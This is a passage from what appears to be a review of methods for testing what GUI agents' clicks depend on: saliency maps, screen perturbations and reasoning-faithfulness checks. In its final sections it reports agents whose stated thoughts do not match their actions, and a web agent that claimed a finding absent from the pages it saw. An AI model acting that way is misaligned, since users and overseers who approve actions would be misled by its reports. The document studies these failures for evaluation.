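The sum runs from the first region to the last. For the label-reading agent's click, the curve 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 gives 0 + 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.70. A closing bracket with a probability of 0.99 throughout would score zero, which suggests that the model could predict it without looking at the screen.

This score could flag actions that a GUI agent chose from the wording alone. Cheng and colleagues found that AgentCPM-GUI relied heavily on wording when it waited or pressed the back key, so those actions would likely have low influence scores.

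The score would misclassify a visual token that depends entirely on one region, because the curve begins with one region already visible. Suppose the Follow button alone raised the click's probability from 0.05 to 0.90 and revealing more regions changed nothing. Every value on the curve would be 0.90, so the score would be zero and the click would appear to come from the language prior. An evaluator can avoid this by also measuring the probability with every region hidden.

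The paper also gives two versions of the formula. The one above adds up how far the curve lies above its lowest point, while the one in the paper's algorithm listing adds up how far it lies below its highest point. The example would score 0.70 with the first and 0.50 with the second. Both give zero for a flat curve, but they can rank other tokens differently, so anyone publishing an influence score should state which version they used.

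### Gradients, activations and attention

Most other methods use the model's internal values instead of hiding parts of the image. Gradient methods calculate how much a small change in the image or in the model's internal features would change the score of an output token. LLaVA-CAM uses these gradients to weight the features and draw a map, while IGOS++ uses them to adjust a mask over the image. Gradient methods need far fewer model runs than greedy search does, but Chen, Guo and colleagues argue that noise and long answers easily disturb gradients.

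Activation methods look for parts of the image whose internal features match the output. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, the Token Activation Map (TAM). For each visual token, TAM multiplies the features by the weights the model uses to predict a given word, and keeps the positive results.

Such a map also picks up traces of earlier words. In one caption, the map for "fork" also lit up areas connected with "plate", which the model had already written. TAM averages the maps of earlier tokens, giving more weight to those most closely related to the current one. It scales this average to fit the current map and subtracts it. A filter over small windows then removes isolated specks.

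This correction could remove real evidence for a click. An agent that writes "Tap the Follow button" before its coordinates may rely on the button to produce both the text and the coordinates. TAM could then subtract the button from the map for the coordinates, even though it guided the click. Chen, Guo and colleagues also note that TAM explains only one token at a time, while a click usually takes several.

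Li and colleagues reject tests that hide parts of the image, arguing that a changed image leads the model to write different text. They measure how well a map overlaps with the object a word names, and how little it lights up for words such as "is" and "the", which should not correspond to anything in the image. They combine the two measures because a map that shows almost nothing can still do well on the second. Attention Rollout, an older method, scored 96.5% on such words but 5.74% on objects. EAGLE addresses the problem of changing text by supplying the original tokens, but it remains unclear whether that makes its maps a reliable guide to what a click depends on.

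Attention methods use the weights with which a model combines information from different tokens. These weights are easy to read from an open model and can help find a target. *Zoom to Essence* (2026) measures attention at the opening bracket and the commas, just before the model writes each coordinate of a bounding box. It then enlarges the part of the screen with the most attention and repeats the process.

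Gradient, activation and attention methods all need access to the model's internals. The EAGLE paper calls its method black-box because it doesn't, but EAGLE does need the probability of each chosen token with the earlier tokens supplied. A closed model that returns only its finished answer doesn't provide those probabilities. Without them, an outside evaluator could still hide regions and record whether the click moves, but would detect only large effects and couldn't compare regions the way EAGLE does.

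### When the attention map chooses the click

In some models, the highlighted region is part of the click decision. GUI-Actor (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) outputs a marker token where other models output coordinates. An added component, the action head, compares the marker with every patch of the screenshot and turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. The patches with the most weight become the candidates for the click.

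To compute the attention weights, the action head converts the marker into a list of numbers z and each patch i into a list zi of the same length d. For each patch, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the square root of d. It then applies an exponential function to make all the results positive and divides each one by their total.

During training, every patch that the target box touches counts as correct, and the model learns to spread its attention evenly over those patches. If patches are 32 pixels a side, the Follow button on the invented page touches 24 of them, so each should get about 4% of the attention. An ordinary coordinate model learns from a single point, even though a click anywhere on the button would work.

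The patches also limit precision. The 24 patches cover about 24,600 pixels, while the button covers 16,000. The centres of the leftmost patches are at x = 688, 12 pixels outside the button. Wang and Huang make this objection to patch-based methods in general, because one patch can span the target, a neighbouring control and the background. Their Seg2Click predicts the clickable area at the pixel level instead.

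GUI-Actor's 7-billion-parameter version scored 40.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Wu and colleagues trained coordinate models on the same data and from the same base model, and these scored 15.6% with points and 13.8% with boxes. The gap was much smaller on ScreenSpot-v2, where GUI-Actor scored 89.5% and the coordinate models scored 87.0% with points and 86.2% with boxes. Newer models score far higher on ScreenSpot-Pro, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing designs.

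Wu and colleagues also froze the base model and trained only the action head and the new tokens. This version scored 73.5% on ScreenSpot, compared with 55.3% for the unmodified base model writing coordinates. They conclude that the base model could already interpret much of the screen and that training on coordinates mostly trains it to output locations as numbers. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) extends this approach by training the model's own attention to select the patches, without a separate action head.

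GUI-Actor can also propose several places to click. When told to check the shopping cart, it highlighted both the cart icon at the top right and clickable "shopping cart" text in the centre of the page, though the target box covered only the icon. An optional second model, the verifier, can then estimate whether each candidate, marked with a red circle on the screenshot, fits the instruction. Adding the verifier raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score to 44.2%, but it means the agent may not click the region with the most attention.

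Without the verifier, an evaluator can see exactly which patch produced a click, but it is harder to tell why the model chose it. The marker token carries information from the whole screenshot and the instruction, and the action head mixes information between patches before it compares them. A GUI-Actor model with position memory could therefore put its attention on the upper right of any profile page. Its map would highlight the Follow button on the original page and pass the pointing game, but would highlight Like after the buttons swapped places.

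## The view that only changing the input shows what a click depends on

Swapping the Follow and Like buttons shows whether an agent has memorised a button's position, which a heat map of the original page can miss. Supporters of a third view generalise from this, arguing that a claim about what a click depends on is a claim about what the agent would do if the screen were different. The direct way to check it is therefore to change the screen and run the agent again.

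An intervention is a deliberate change to the screenshot or the instruction, made to see whether the agent's action changes. The agent answers again after the change, whereas EAGLE hides parts of the screen and scores the original answer. The evaluator needs only the actions before and after the change, so the test also works on closed commercial agents.

Before making a change, the evaluator has to decide what a good agent would do next. The table shows four changes to the invented profile page.

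| Change | Label-reading agent | Position-memory agent |
|---|---|---|
| The Follow and Like buttons swap places | Clicks (560, 340) | Clicks (800, 340) |
| The Follow button disappears | Scrolls or looks elsewhere | Clicks (800, 340) |
| The Follow button changes colour | Clicks (800, 340) | Clicks (800, 340) |
| The instruction becomes "Like this page" | Clicks (560, 340) | Clicks (560, 340) |

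Only the first two changes distinguish the agents. In the last row, the new instruction is to click the Like button, but that button is in its usual place, so an agent that relies on remembered positions also finds it. An evaluator who suspects that an agent relies on a particular cue therefore has to choose a change that affects that cue.

### Removing the target

Agent-ScanKit, which Cheng and colleagues released in October 2025, starts from screenshots on which an agent has already given the right answer. The agent also receives a step instruction that names the action to take. The researchers then alter the screenshot in one of three ways:

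- Masking puts a 50-pixel black block over the target.
- Editing removes the target and fills the gap by blending in the neighbouring pixels.
- Zooming divides the screenshot into quarters and enlarges the quarter that contains the target to full size.

Three measures compare the agent's answers before and after the change. The accuracy drop is the success rate on the original screenshots minus the rate on the altered ones. The agent got every original item right, so a drop of 13.3 points means 13.3% of its answers became wrong. Visual memory consistency is the share of items on which the new click lands within 50 pixels of the old one. The reflection score is the share on which the agent, instead of clicking, goes back, returns to the home screen, waits or declares the task complete.

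After masking or editing, an agent that notices the change should lose accuracy, because the scoring still counts a click as correct if it lands near the place where the target used to be. After zooming, the target is still visible but has moved, so a good agent should follow it and keep its accuracy. In all three cases, high consistency suggests that the agent is clicking from habit.

The table gives the accuracy drop in points, followed by the consistency in per cent, for five of the 11 agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

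| Agent | Masked | Edited | Zoomed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis-7B | 7.3 / 94.4 | 13.7 / 83.5 | 98.8 / 86.0 |
| Aguvis-7B | 13.3 / 99.5 | 1.8 / 97.2 | 47.0 / 0.65 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 15.6 / 79.5 | 37.0 / 54.2 | 44.6 / 0.40 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 44.9 / 60.6 | 27.2 / 64.7 | 56.6 / 0.77 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 49.8 / 46.0 | 36.4 / 56.0 | 42.9 / 1.31 |

When the target was masked, Aguvis-7B clicked the same spot almost every time, while AgentCPM-GUI-8B clicked the same spot on fewer than half of the items. AgentCPM-GUI-8B also went back, went home, waited or stopped on 18.2% of items, compared with 0.02% for Aguvis-7B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most current agents rely heavily on spatial memory, and that agents trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning rely on it somewhat less.

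The two figures for Aguvis-7B are hard to reconcile. If nearly all its clicks stayed within 50 pixels of a correct click, 13.3% of them could have become wrong only if many had started near the edge of the area counted as correct, or if the two measures cover different items. A click counts as correct if it is within 14% of the screen's width and height from the reference point. On the invented page, that area is an oval reaching 140 pixels to each side of the Follow button's centre and 280 pixels above and below it. The oval has nearly eight times the button's area. The accuracy drop is therefore a coarse measure, and consistency is a better guide to whether the click moved.

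The mask itself can also be a problem, because a black block in place of a button can look like a button. A person told to tap Follow might well try the dark rectangle beside Like, and that choice would still be based on the screen. The block may also fail to hide the whole target. A square 50 pixels on a side would cover about 16% of the Follow button and leave some of the word readable.

Editing avoids the first of these worries because it leaves no dark shape on the screen. If the black block had been attracting clicks, the accuracy drop should grow once the block is gone. This happened with GUI-R1-7B, whose drop rose from 15.6 to 37.0 points, and to a lesser degree with OS-Genesis-7B. But the drop shrank for eight of the 11 agents. AgentCPM-GUI-8B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B seem to have treated the block as a sign that something was wrong. They clicked the usual spot more often when the screen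 looked normal, so masking understates their habit of clicking there. In one example, GUI-Owl-7B did the opposite, tapping the target's place when a block covered it but exploring the screen when the target had been edited out.

Aguvis-7B is the clearest case in the edited condition. It lost only 1.8 points, and 97.2% of its clicks stayed in place with no patch to attract them. But editing uses the same 50 pixels as masking, so part of a large button could remain visible.

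Editing the screenshot doesn't answer the objection that the step instruction still names the element. An agent told to tap Follow may reasonably infer the button's location from the rest of the page. In an extra experiment, UI-TARS-7B-SFT got 15.1% of the masked items right with neither the screenshot nor the step instruction. It got 53.8% right when given the masked screenshot without the step instruction, and only slightly more when the instruction was added. Most of the clicks on missing targets therefore seem to come from the surrounding layout rather than the element's name.

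Choosing only items that an agent had answered correctly is a sensible way to find correct clicks made for poor reasons, but it gives each agent its own set of items. If an agent succeeds mainly on standard pages, with buttons in their usual places, then remembering button positions will work well on its set. The 99.5% for Aguvis-7B and the 46.0% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B may partly reflect this difference, and neither is a percentage of all the clicks the agent makes.

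Every test that removes the target has a more basic problem. Suppose an agent reads the label when it can see one and falls back on the usual position when it can't. With the Follow button gone, it would click the same spot as the position-memory agent, even though it used the label on the original page. An unchanged click therefore shows that the agent could manage without the target, but not that it ignored the target when it was visible.

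Zooming helps tell these agents apart because it puts the label and the remembered position in different places. On the invented page, the upper right quarter contains the whole Follow button and most of Like. When zooming makes that quarter fill the screen, the centre of Follow moves from (800, 340) to (600, 680). An agent that reads the label should click there, while one that has memorised a fixed position still clicks (800, 340), which is now 260 pixels above the button.

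The two OS-Genesis models behaved like the second agent. On the zoomed screens, their clicks stayed within 50 pixels of the original click in 86.0% and 95.6% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 98.8 and 96.2 points, although the target was visible and larger than before. Since no black patch or missing element can explain this, it is the study's best evidence that some agents rely on memorized coordinates.

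For most of the other models, consistency fell below 6% after zooming, and for all but one of these it fell below 1.5%. Aguvis-7B almost never moved its click when the target disappeared but almost always moved it when the whole image changed scale, so it cannot have been repeating fixed coordinates. It may have used the label when it was visible, or located the target from the elements around it.

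All 11 agents lost at least 36 points when the screen was zoomed to a quarter of the page. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as weak reasoning, but zooming also removes context that an agent could properly use to understand the task. The drop alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent failed because the target had moved from its usual spot or because the rest of the page was gone.

A smaller weakness is that the reflection score doesn't count scrolling, which is often what an agent should do when it can't find its target. The score does count declaring the task complete, which would be a mistake if the account still needed following. UI-TARS-1.5-7B changed the type of its action on 25.6% of the masked items, but its reflection score was only 4.0%. Some of the changed actions that the score didn't count may have been sensible attempts to find the target.

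### Changing the screen around the target

If the target stays in view, the right response is easier to define, because the agent should still click it. In GUI-Perturbed (April 2026), Wang and colleagues used this approach on 390 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks recorded on real websites. Mind2Web includes saved copies of the pages, so a program can alter a page's code, re-render it in a browser and find the target's new position.

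Each page has four versions: the original, one with shuffled buttons and a new visual style, one at 70% browser zoom, and one with smaller text. Each version comes with a direct instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one that identifies the target by a neighbouring element. Reviewers kept a step only if the target box was correct and the instruction unambiguous in all four versions.

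The study compares three models with 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general vision-language model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a version of it with extensive further training on interfaces, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS with added reinforcement learning that uses a click reward. Because each model builds on the previous one, any differences between them likely come from the later training.

The table shows the click success rate on the original pages and at 70% zoom, in per cent.

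| Model | Direct: original / zoomed | Relational: original / zoomed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 / 83.6 | 45.0 / 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 / 84.9 | 35.0 / 29.6 |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 / 89.2 | 65.8 / 57.8 |

Zooming out cost the models between 3 and 8 points. Only the drop for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with direct instructions was small enough to be chance.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to memorised positions. They saw models click elements that had moved into the target's full-size position, as would be expected if the models had memorised it. But zooming out also makes the target smaller. At 70%, the Follow button would shrink from 200 by 80 pixels to 140 by 56, about half its original area, and its text would be harder to read. An agent that found the right button but clicked slightly imprecisely would miss more often. Counting how many of the new misses landed on the target's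 old position would show how much each explanation contributes.

The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the outcome differs between the original page and the altered one. It includes changes that cancel out in the net change in accuracy. If a new style turns 50 hits into misses and 50 misses into hits, the success rate stays the same, but the flip rate counts all 100 items whose outcome changed for a reason that should not have mattered.

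The next table adds up the results for all three models, both kinds of instruction, and answers with and without written reasoning. Each row covers 4,680 pairs.

| Change | Hit became miss | Miss became hit | Flip rate | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points |
| New style and button order | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

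Changing the style and zooming have almost equal flip rates, but changing the style caused a statistically significant net loss in only one of 12 comparisons, against nine of 12 for zooming. A developer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the agent copes well with a redesign, while a user might find that it now misses a button it used to click correctly and clicks another it used to miss.

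Flips in both directions are evidence of what a click depends on. An item that changes from a miss to a hit when buttons move is as much a sign of sensitivity to layout as one that changes from a hit to a miss. Flip rates were also higher for relational instructions than for direct ones. With GTA1-7B, the new style flipped 21.5% of the relational outcomes and 9.7% of the direct ones.

The flip rate can still miss a change, because it compares hits and misses instead of the clicks themselves. If an agent clicks Like on one version and the background on the other, and neither is the target, the pair counts as unchanged. But a shift of a few pixels counts as a flip if it crosses the edge of the target box. If a model's answers involve any randomness, some flips might also occur when it sees the same page twice. A repeat run on unchanged pages would give a baseline to subtract.

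Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the altered pages also don't look like pages a real company would publish. They accept this because an unrealistic colour can still reveal that an agent relies on colour. However, the flip rates therefore don't predict how often an ordinary redesign would cause problems for an agent.

They also tried to remove the weakness by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B on altered pages. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, equal here to 0.042% of the model's parameters. None of the training mixtures improved accuracy on average, and increasing the data from 6,500 to about 25,000 examples made it worse. After training, zooming still caused a significant loss of accuracy in 27 of 28 tests. Varying the screens wasn't enough in this experiment, though more extensive training could give a different result.

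Adding distracting content is another way to change the surroundings. Most research on it has studied pages designed to mislead an agent. Wang and colleagues point to GUI-Robust, which adds ordinary problems such as pop-ups and error dialogs, and to WorldGUI, which starts desktop tasks from different states. Neither isolates the visual property that caused a failure.

In a simpler test, described in *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) pasted screenshots of Windows programs onto a background image, so that each program appeared as a smaller window on a desktop. OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent, clicked outside the target box 13.5% of the time on the original screenshots and 33.1% of the time with the background. The miss rate rose from 20.6% to 38.9% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and from 41.2% to 73.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

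These increases are much larger than those from browser zoom, but they are ambiguous in the same way, because the window is smaller and in a new position, and the background adds things to look at. Keeping the window at full size and changing only its surroundings would measure the effect of distraction separately.

### Changing the wording

Relational instructions caused the largest losses in GUI-Perturbed. On the original pages, success rates were lower with relational instructions than with direct ones, by 27 points for GTA1-7B, 42 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 56 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. When UI-TARS wrote out a thought before answering, its gap narrowed from 63 points to 49, so the screenshot contained information the model didn't use when it answered immediately.

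UI-TARS-1.5-7B was better than the general model it came from at finding elements by name, but worse at following relational instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that supervised training on interface data makes models better at matching names to elements but worse at handling spatial relations. GTA1-7B recovered the loss after reinforcement learning. The comparison supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because it includes only one model at each stage.

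The drop isn't direct evidence that the agent relies on an off-target cue. The neighbouring element is legitimate context, and an agent that clicks for the right reasons could still fail to find that element or to work out the target's location from it.

Comparing several descriptions of one element avoids part of this problem, since each description should lead to the same click. Jandial and colleagues collected 1,712 instructions for elements in 100 desktop screenshots, about 17 per element. An instruction might identify an element by its appearance, its neighbours or the section it belongs to. GPT-4.1 wrote and filtered the instructions, and people reviewed the result.

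Their main measure is how far a model's clicks scatter. If c1 to cK are the clicks for K descriptions of one element, and c is their average position, then:

spread = (1/K) × Σ |ck − c| / d

Here d is the diagonal of the target box. Operator had an average spread of 0.32, which would be about 69 pixels for a target the size of the Follow button. With the added background, its spread rose to 1.02, or about 220 pixels for the same target. The models were much less sensitive to phrasing. When only the phrasing changed, Operator missed the box 3.0% of the time, and even the weakest model missed only 14.0%. The models' difficulties came mainly from what a description referred to rather than its wording.

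A low spread doesn't prove that an agent understands the instruction, because an agent that ignored it and always clicked the same place would have a spread of zero. The share of clicks outside the box would be high if that place was wrong, but not if it happened to be the target. To test whether the agent's clicks depend on the wording, an evaluator also needs pairs of instructions that should lead to different clicks.

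Jahin and Parvez (2026) built a benchmark of such pairs, called twins, in *GUI-PRIMITIVES*. Twins share a screenshot and a landmark but have different instructions. One might ask for the icon to the left of a button and the other for the icon to the right. The correct target differs between the twins, so an agent that always chooses the most prominent candidate will get only one twin right.

The 994 items cover seven spatial relations, including above and below, inside and outside, nearest and farthest, and first and second in a list. Of these items, 290 use real desktop screenshots and 704 use screens drawn by a program. In 253 of the 497 pairs of twins, the verb, the noun or the way of quoting the landmark differs as well as the relation word, so a changed click might not be due to the relation word alone.

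Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 19 models, with 31.3% of its clicks inside the target box. GPT-5 reached 26.5%. People chose the right box 96.9% of the time, but they had only two to choose from, while the models could click anywhere.

If an agent gives nearly identical clicks for "left of" and "right of", it has probably ignored the relation word. Jahin and Parvez count two clicks as nearly identical when the distance between them is less than 10% of the screenshot's shorter side. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave nearly identical clicks in 37% of pairs with a failure, Claude Opus 4.7 in 25% and GPT-5 in 24%.

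The threshold is too large for some pairs. Candidates in the list items are typically 4% of the screen's diagonal apart. On a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, that is 88 pixels, which is below the threshold of 108, so an agent could choose two different rows and still appear to have chosen the same one. The measure works as intended for a typical pair in the whole benchmark, whose candidates would be nearly 400 pixels apart on the same screen.

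Most failures were clicks that landed on neither candidate, which made up between 60% and 92% of all clicks, depending on the relation. When a click did land on one of the two, it was on the right one about 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, and nearest and farthest. On the 185 items that survived human review, Claude Opus 4.7 clicked one of the candidates 62 times and was correct 60 times, so it could apply the relation word but usually missed both elements.

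The models chose the right candidate only about 55% of the time when the relation was inside versus outside or visible versus hidden, which is not reliably better than tossing a coin. All the test items for these relations come from computer-drawn screens, so it is unclear whether the models would do as badly on real screens.

On failed items, 28% of Claude Opus 4.7's clicks and 21% of GPT-5's landed on or near the element that the instruction mentioned only as a point of reference. A model that matches words to the screen without working out how the target relates to that element would make this mistake.

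The models also generally got both twins right less often than they would if the two results were unrelated. In that case, an agent that gets 30% of items right would get both twins right in 9% of pairs. In earlier work on photographs, researchers took such a shortfall as a sign that relation words confuse a model, but a position habit produces the same pattern. An agent that always clicked the left candidate would be correct on half of the left and right items but never on both twins.

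Some results suggest such a habit. Fifteen of the 19 models did better on "left of" than on "right of", and the average gap across all 19 was 17 points. Jahin and Parvez suggest that frequently used controls tend to be on the left. However, GUI-Perturbed found higher success for "right" than for "left" or "above". The preferred side may therefore depend on the screens and landmarks in a benchmark as much as on the models.

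Jahin and Parvez also changed the screenshot while keeping the instruction. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B each instruction with a blank screen, with the screenshot from another item of the same kind, and with a heavily blurred copy:

| Screenshot | Correct clicks |
|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% |
| Blurred | 16.7% |
| From another item | 14.8% |
| Blank | 6.5% |

They conclude from the drops that the benchmark tests use of the screen. The result with the wrong screenshot supports this less well, because the model kept two thirds of its original score. The computer-drawn screens share a fixed layout, with a toolbar at the top, a list on the left and a grid in the middle, so the wrong screenshot often resembles the right one. List items also make up about half of this model's correct answers, and the second row of one list may be in much the same place as the second row of another. Whatever the reason,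 many of these clicks didn't depend on the screenshot that belonged to the instruction.

In a final intervention, the researchers put numbered marks on the two candidates and asked each model to pick one by number. GPT-5's score rose from about 30% to 87%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 22% to 57%. Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 9 points, which could be chance. The marks remove the need to search the screen, so the large gains fit the finding that the models often fail to reach either candidate.

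### When several clicks would be acceptable

In the tests so far, each instruction has one right target, but users also make open requests, such as choosing a laptop from a page of search results. Any laptop might do, and the success rate can't show why an agent picked one over another.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, studied this situation with saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR. They took the first item on each page and created up to 48 versions of it, changing features such as its background colour, size, font, sharpness and position on the page, but not its text. The agent could scroll and then choose an item to click.

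Each agent completed 50 trials on each version. The target click rate is the share of trials in which the agent clicked the selected item, and the target mention rate is the share in which its written reasoning referred to that item, as judged by another language model. The agents' answers vary from trial to trial, so the repeated trials on the original page provide a baseline, which the flip rates lack.

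A coloured background raised an item's click rate by 11.7 points on average. Enlarging the item also raised the rate, while moving it down the page or into a sidebar usually lowered it. On the Booking page, UI-TARS 7B chose the first hotel in 18% of trials and never chose it after the researchers moved it to the middle of the list. Fonts and text colours had no consistent effect across the agents.

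The table shows some of the largest changes, as averages over the websites, in per cent.

| Agent | Change to the item | Clicks: before / after | Mentions: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | Orange background | 36.4 / 49.6 | 64.8 / 66.8 |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | Moved to the sidebar | 36.4 / 5.5 | 64.8 / 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.5 times larger | 32.0 / 68.0 | 55.0 / 65.2 |
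| GLM-4.1V-9B | Green background | 28.0 / 77.0 | 41.4 / 39.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | Purple background | 28.0 / 6.0 | 41.4 / 39.4 |

Some changes didn't apply to every site, so the averages before and after can cover different pages. Even so, a jump from 28% to 77% is far larger than the variation expected from repeated trials. The purple background had the opposite effect on the same agent, so a strong colour doesn't always attract clicks.

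Yu and colleagues report that items with high click rates generally have high mention rates, and they interpret changes that raise both rates as attracting the agent's attention. GLM-4.1V-9B doesn't fit that account, because its clicks nearly tripled with the green background and fell sharply with the purple one, while its written reasoning mentioned the item about equally often in both cases. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed the effect of colour.

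None of these choices was wrong by a benchmark's standard, because the item fitted the request before and after the change. But a user who asks for a laptop presumably wants an agent that compares prices and specifications. Those were identical in every version, so the changed colour, size or position is the only feature of the page that can explain the difference in choices.

### Which agents the tests cover

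The five studies differ widely in the agents they tested.

| Study | Date | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | October 2025 | 18 | None |
| Yu and colleagues | January 2026 | 3 | OpenAI's computer-use agent |
| Jandial and colleagues | March 2026 | 11 | OpenAI's Operator |
| Wang and colleagues | April 2026 | 3 | None |
| Jahin and Parvez | August 2026 | 12 | 7, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 |

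The most recent closed models in the table are the ones Jahin and Parvez queried in May 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones. None of the five studies includes the open models that score above 70% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

There is least evidence from the tests that bear most directly on position memory. None of the studies removed the target from a closed agent's screen. Zooming clearly exposed a habit of clicking remembered coordinates, but only in two small models from 2024. Better models may have lost this habit, or they may have a subtler form of it that appears only when the layout looks normal, as it did in AgentCPM-GUI-8B.

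Outsiders can run these tests on commercial agents, but they need to account for image resizing. Jahin and Parvez found that the companies' services shrink large screenshots before passing them to the model, then return coordinates for the smaller image. On a screenshot 3,840 pixels wide, GPT-5 returned a point near (662, 541) when the target was at about (1940, 1600). An evaluator who doesn't scale the coordinates back up will record a miss and underestimate the distance between two different clicks. Before the researchers corrected for this, GPT-5 appeared to ignore the relation word in 41% of its failed pairs, compared with 24% afterwards.

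## The view that the agent's stated reasoning should be checked against the screen

Many GUI agents write a short thought before each action. UI-TARS, for example, is usually prompted to write a small plan that ends with one sentence naming the next action and its target. A person can read that sentence, look for the element on the screenshot, and see whether the click landed on it. This check doesn't require altered screens or access to the model's internals, so an evaluator can apply it to every step.

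This check also matters to users who supervise an agent, because they can read its thoughts more easily than its coordinates. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn that a plausible thought can lead users to approve a harmful action.

### Two requirements for a faithful step

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, define what a faithful step would be. The agent receives an input x, made up of the instruction and the current screen, and returns a thought z and an action a. The step is faithful if it meets two requirements:

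- **Evidence groundedness:** the thought and the action both depend strictly on x.
- **Internal consistency:** the action a carries out the intent stated in z.

The agent that clicks from a memorized position fails the first requirement even when it clicks the right button, because its click doesn't depend on the current screen. An agent that plans to type a name but taps instead fails the second.

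If the evidence is missing or contradictory, no click can meet the first requirement. Hu and colleagues want the agent to go back, return to the home screen or end the task instead. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) describes a prompt with a similar aim, which tells the agent to compare the instruction with what is visible and to report failure if the instruction contradicts itself or the target doesn't match.

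To test for this behaviour, Hu and colleagues made "Trap" items from recorded Android steps by covering or painting over the key part of the screen, or by changing the instruction so that it no longer fitted. The test set has 677 Trap items and 954 ordinary ones, called General.

They trained Qwen3-VL-8B first with supervised fine-tuning on about 4,000 ordinary steps and 1,950 Trap steps, then with reinforcement learning. The reward gave 85% of the weight to matching the reference action and 15% to consistency between thought and action.

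The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same input, here eight, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all eight get the same reward, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens often when the right answer is a single button press. Late in training, 48% of the answers had almost no effect on the model. Hu and colleagues therefore add two artificial rewards, 0 and 1, to each group. If all eight answers get a reward of 1, the average becomes 0.9, so each answer is 0.1 above it and the model still learns a little from them.

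The table shows the share of steps with the right action and the right details, in per cent.

| Model | Trap | General |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 26.88 | 26.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 13.88 | 60.38 |
| After the first stage | 71.20 | 60.59 |
| After both stages | 80.21 | 65.62 |
| Trained without Trap items | 16.84 | 67.09 |

The gain was largest on altered screens, where success rose from 5.10% to 83.50%. On ordinary steps, the agent still stopped needlessly only about 5% of the time.

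The last row shows that the agent learned to back out by training on the Trap examples. Ordinary training barely helped, even with a reward for consistency. But when Hu and colleagues trained on one collection of tasks and tested on another, Trap success rose from 7.54% to 76.73% while General success fell from 53.27% to 35.10%. With the collections swapped, Trap success rose from 16.76% to 51.74% and General success fell from 61.53% to 50.67%.

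A high Trap score shows that an agent notices when something is wrong with the screen or the instruction. It is weaker evidence about ordinary clicks, because the right response to every Trap item is to back out. An agent could learn to do that and still click Follow from habit on every normal page.

The test of the second requirement has a larger gap. Hu and colleagues used a rule to count the steps on which the action contradicted the thought, and the share fell from 59.29% to 17.17%. But the rule only compares words such as "tap", "type" or "swipe" in the thought with the type of action and any typed text or swipe direction. It doesn't check whether a click lands on the element named in the thought. After the Follow and Like buttons swap places, an agent that writes "Tap the Follow button" and taps Like would count as consistent.

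Consistency is also a poor goal by itself. When it was the only reward, General success fell to 5.66%, while the agent chose the right type of action on 98.23% of Trap items. The agent had probably learned to say it would back out, and then do so, on almost every screen.

### Checking the answer to a whole task

An agent also makes claims when it reports the result of a task. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks those claims against the pages the agent visited. In one case, an agent had to find out what the health site WebMD says about burnout. It reported that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but it had seen only a page of loosely related search results that didn't contain this statement.

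The benchmark has 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, annotators listed the evidence an agent must see before it can answer. A request for compact furniture for occasional guests, for example, requires evidence that an item can serve as a bed and fits a small room. A judge model then extracts the text and visual details from the agent's saved screenshots and uses them to calculate three rates:

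- The task success rate (TSR) is the share of tasks with an answer that appears to do what the user asked.
- The evidence success rate (ESR) counts only those successes for which the required evidence appeared on the agent's screens.
- The grounded success rate (GSR) counts only those that also have their main claims supported by that evidence.

The table gives all three for each agent, in per cent. The first three are computer-use agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the others are open models.

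| Agent | English: TSR / ESR / GSR | Korean: TSR / ESR / GSR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1 / 70.0 / 55.7 | 81.3 / 70.7 / 45.3 |
| Claude | 80.0 / 57.1 / 35.7 | 74.0 / 42.0 / 30.0 |
| GPT | 70.0 / 61.4 / 51.4 | 56.7 / 44.0 / 27.3 |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 57.1 / 51.4 / 45.7 | 16.0 / 10.0 / 4.7 |
| Fara-7B | 57.1 / 50.0 / 35.7 | 8.0 / 0.7 / 0.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 54.3 / 35.7 / 22.9 | 24.0 / 13.3 / 10.0 |

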